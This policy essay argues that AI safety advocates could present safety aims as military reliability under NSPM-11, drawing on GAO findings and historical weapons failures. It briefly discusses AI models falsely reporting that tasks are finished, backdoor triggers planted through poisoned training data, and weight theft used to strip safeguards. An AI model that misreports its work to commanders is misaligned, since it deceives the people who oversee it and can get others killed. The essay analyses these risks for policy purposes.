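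### Which safety aims survive the translation

Reliability means performing as the user requires, so a safety aim can be presented as military reliability if failing to achieve it would hurt the user. The table sorts the main aims on that basis.

| Safety aim | Military argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable behavior | Crews can plan only around a system whose behavior they know | Survives |
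| Resistance to sabotage | China might corrupt training data or plant hidden triggers | Survives |
| Detection of deception | A model that cheats could give commanders false reports | Survives |
| Security of model weights | A theft would give China the same weapon | Survives |
| Limits on use | Commanders want to choose their own missions | Lost, except for limits already in law |
| Public disclosure | China would read it too | Mostly lost |
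| Slower development | Delay might let China catch up | Lost, except for time to test |
| Protection of third parties | Sparing civilians keeps allies and obeys the law of war | Survives only where commanders require it |

Research on detecting deception may gain the most from being presented as military reliability. When a model sometimes falsely reports that it has finished a task, its developer can treat this as an annoyance and fix it in the next version. But if a model falsely reported to a commander that it had shut down a Chinese radar network, pilots would fly into working air defenses. The same method could catch both false reports, so the Navy would have a reason to pay for research that also helps civilian users.

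The military also has strong reasons to protect model weights. NSPM-11 directs agencies to partner with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff, running joint red-team exercises and improving data center security. Many safety advocates want the same protections, because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards.

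Pentagon software rules show that some AI safety aims can survive without the label. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance in force since 8 September. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. These are ordinary engineering precautions, but the records would help investigators trace a failure to a particular model.

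Presenting AI safety as military reliability does much less for third parties. Suppose the Navy's model disables a port's cranes exactly as ordered, and the same outage stops a shipment of insulin. The model has been reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, yet patients may die. Officers could prevent this by requiring the model to protect medical supplies, and a test could then check that it does. But the protection would depend on the officers who wrote the requirements, and the patients would have no say.

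The remaining legal limits also protect some people better than others. NSPM-11 bars unlawful surveillance and refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". The civil liberties group EPIC responds in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that constitutional protections also apply to noncitizens in the United States.

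### Why advocates might choose this strategy

The strategy's main attraction is that officials could apply a policy the president has signed without accepting any disputed claim about AI. Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, thinks NSPM-11 mostly continues Biden's memorandum, and that experts of both parties have long wanted commanders to answer for how they use AI. If he is right, the arguments should outlast a change of president. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead describes a shift from careful governance to rapid adoption. Both can be accurate, because the memorandum keeps much of the older vocabulary but gives officials far more orders about speed.

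Some advocates have already welcomed the memorandum. *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written by Rocco for Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised NSPM-11. The group had criticized SB 53 as too weak for a federal standard, and it did not have to give up its other positions to support the memorandum.

Reliability could also connect military and civilian rules. NSPM-11 tells officials to keep their policy for national security systems as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other federal AI. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, advises the defense community to support civilian technical standards, risk-assessment tools and safety tools, because adopting them would save money. She is more cautious about legal liability and rules on general-purpose models, which could limit what the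 military can buy. The AI company PrimerAI sponsored her report, but she sorts civilian rules much as the table does. Her sorting suggests that defense officials would support a shared method for testing models and resist a rule that let victims sue.

Finally, war can supply evidence that a warning was right. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran deeper than its setting and often failed to explode. The Navy's weapons bureau at first blamed the crews. In June 1942 officers in Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net and proved that they ran too deep. The holes in the net were harder for the bureau to dismiss than the captains' complaints. Safety researchers who could demonstrate a failure in front of officers would be similarly hard to dismiss, and nobody could plausibly accuse them of helping the enemy.

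The Mark 14 also shows how slowly a military can respond. The Navy did not correct the last of the torpedo's main faults until the autumn of 1943, almost two years after Pearl Harbor. A blockade of Taiwan might be over before anyone with the power to withdraw an AI model heard a similar argument about it.

### Objections and replies

Civil liberties groups have reason to fear that the strategy abandons the people whom military AI might harm. EPIC points out that Biden's memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny for others, and that Trump's has no equivalent. If safety advocates praise the new definitions, they could make the missing prohibitions look unimportant, and officials could then tell Congress that even the safety movement was satisfied.

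Advocates can reply that different groups can press for different things. Engineers could work on reliability with the Pentagon while civil liberties groups asked Congress for prohibitions. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, supports the memorandum's approach to testing but argues that Congress should set the limits on AI in national security. A Senate panel has taken a step in that direction by approving rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The reply is reasonable, but the safety movement is small, and military research money would draw people toward reliability. To keep both efforts going, donors would have to fund the push for prohibitions, because the Pentagon would not.

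Another objection is that a reliable weapon can still do great harm. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Pentagon investigators found that the Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread accurate information. A clearer display might have saved the passengers, but better hardware would not have.

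More reliable weapons could even do more harm, because commanders would use them more often and supervise them less. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. The new text describes future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official insisted that a human is always involved in critical decisions. An advocate who opposes autonomous weapons only because models make mistakes would lose that argument once the models made fewer mistakes.

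Advocates can reply that a wartime government may use AI models whether or not they are reliable. If so, the choice is between a tested model and an untested one, and testing would probably spare some civilians as well as soldiers. This reply is convincing for a cyber model that the Navy has already ordered. It is weaker for a weapon that officers still hesitate to let act alone, because their doubts about its reliability may be the only thing delaying its autonomous use. Advocates could protect themselves by stating at the start that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and by naming the uses they would oppose even if the model worked perfectly.

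The evidence from 2026 raises a more practical doubt, which is whether the Pentagon will do the work that its own interest in reliability requires. KJZZ describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. It surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different military AI project, about the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI:

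- six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in real operations;
- four said the project's requirements did not match the principles;
- three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot show how common these gaps are, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The staffing shortage is harder to excuse. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten posts for the division that helps teach the principles, but it had filled only three by February 2026, and the GAO did not expect it to fill the rest. In a separate review, the GAO found that after Hegseth reorganized the office overseeing operational weapons tests in 2025, it lost many of the civilians who assess individual programs. Having cut testers in peacetime, the Pentagon is unlikely to hire them back in the first weeks of a war, when it will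 want new weapons quickly.

Advocates can answer that these gaps are a reason to use the argument, because a member of Congress who doesn't care about AI safety may still be angry that soldiers have untested weapons. But members would need to know about failed tests, and NSPM-11 calls for publishing the standard test methods only "where appropriate". A newer order could also make it harder for Congress to learn of failures. On 20 November, according to Crowell & Moring, Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Congress could rely less on contractors if it used the annual defense bill to require the Pentagon to report every failed test of a frontier model to the armed services committees.
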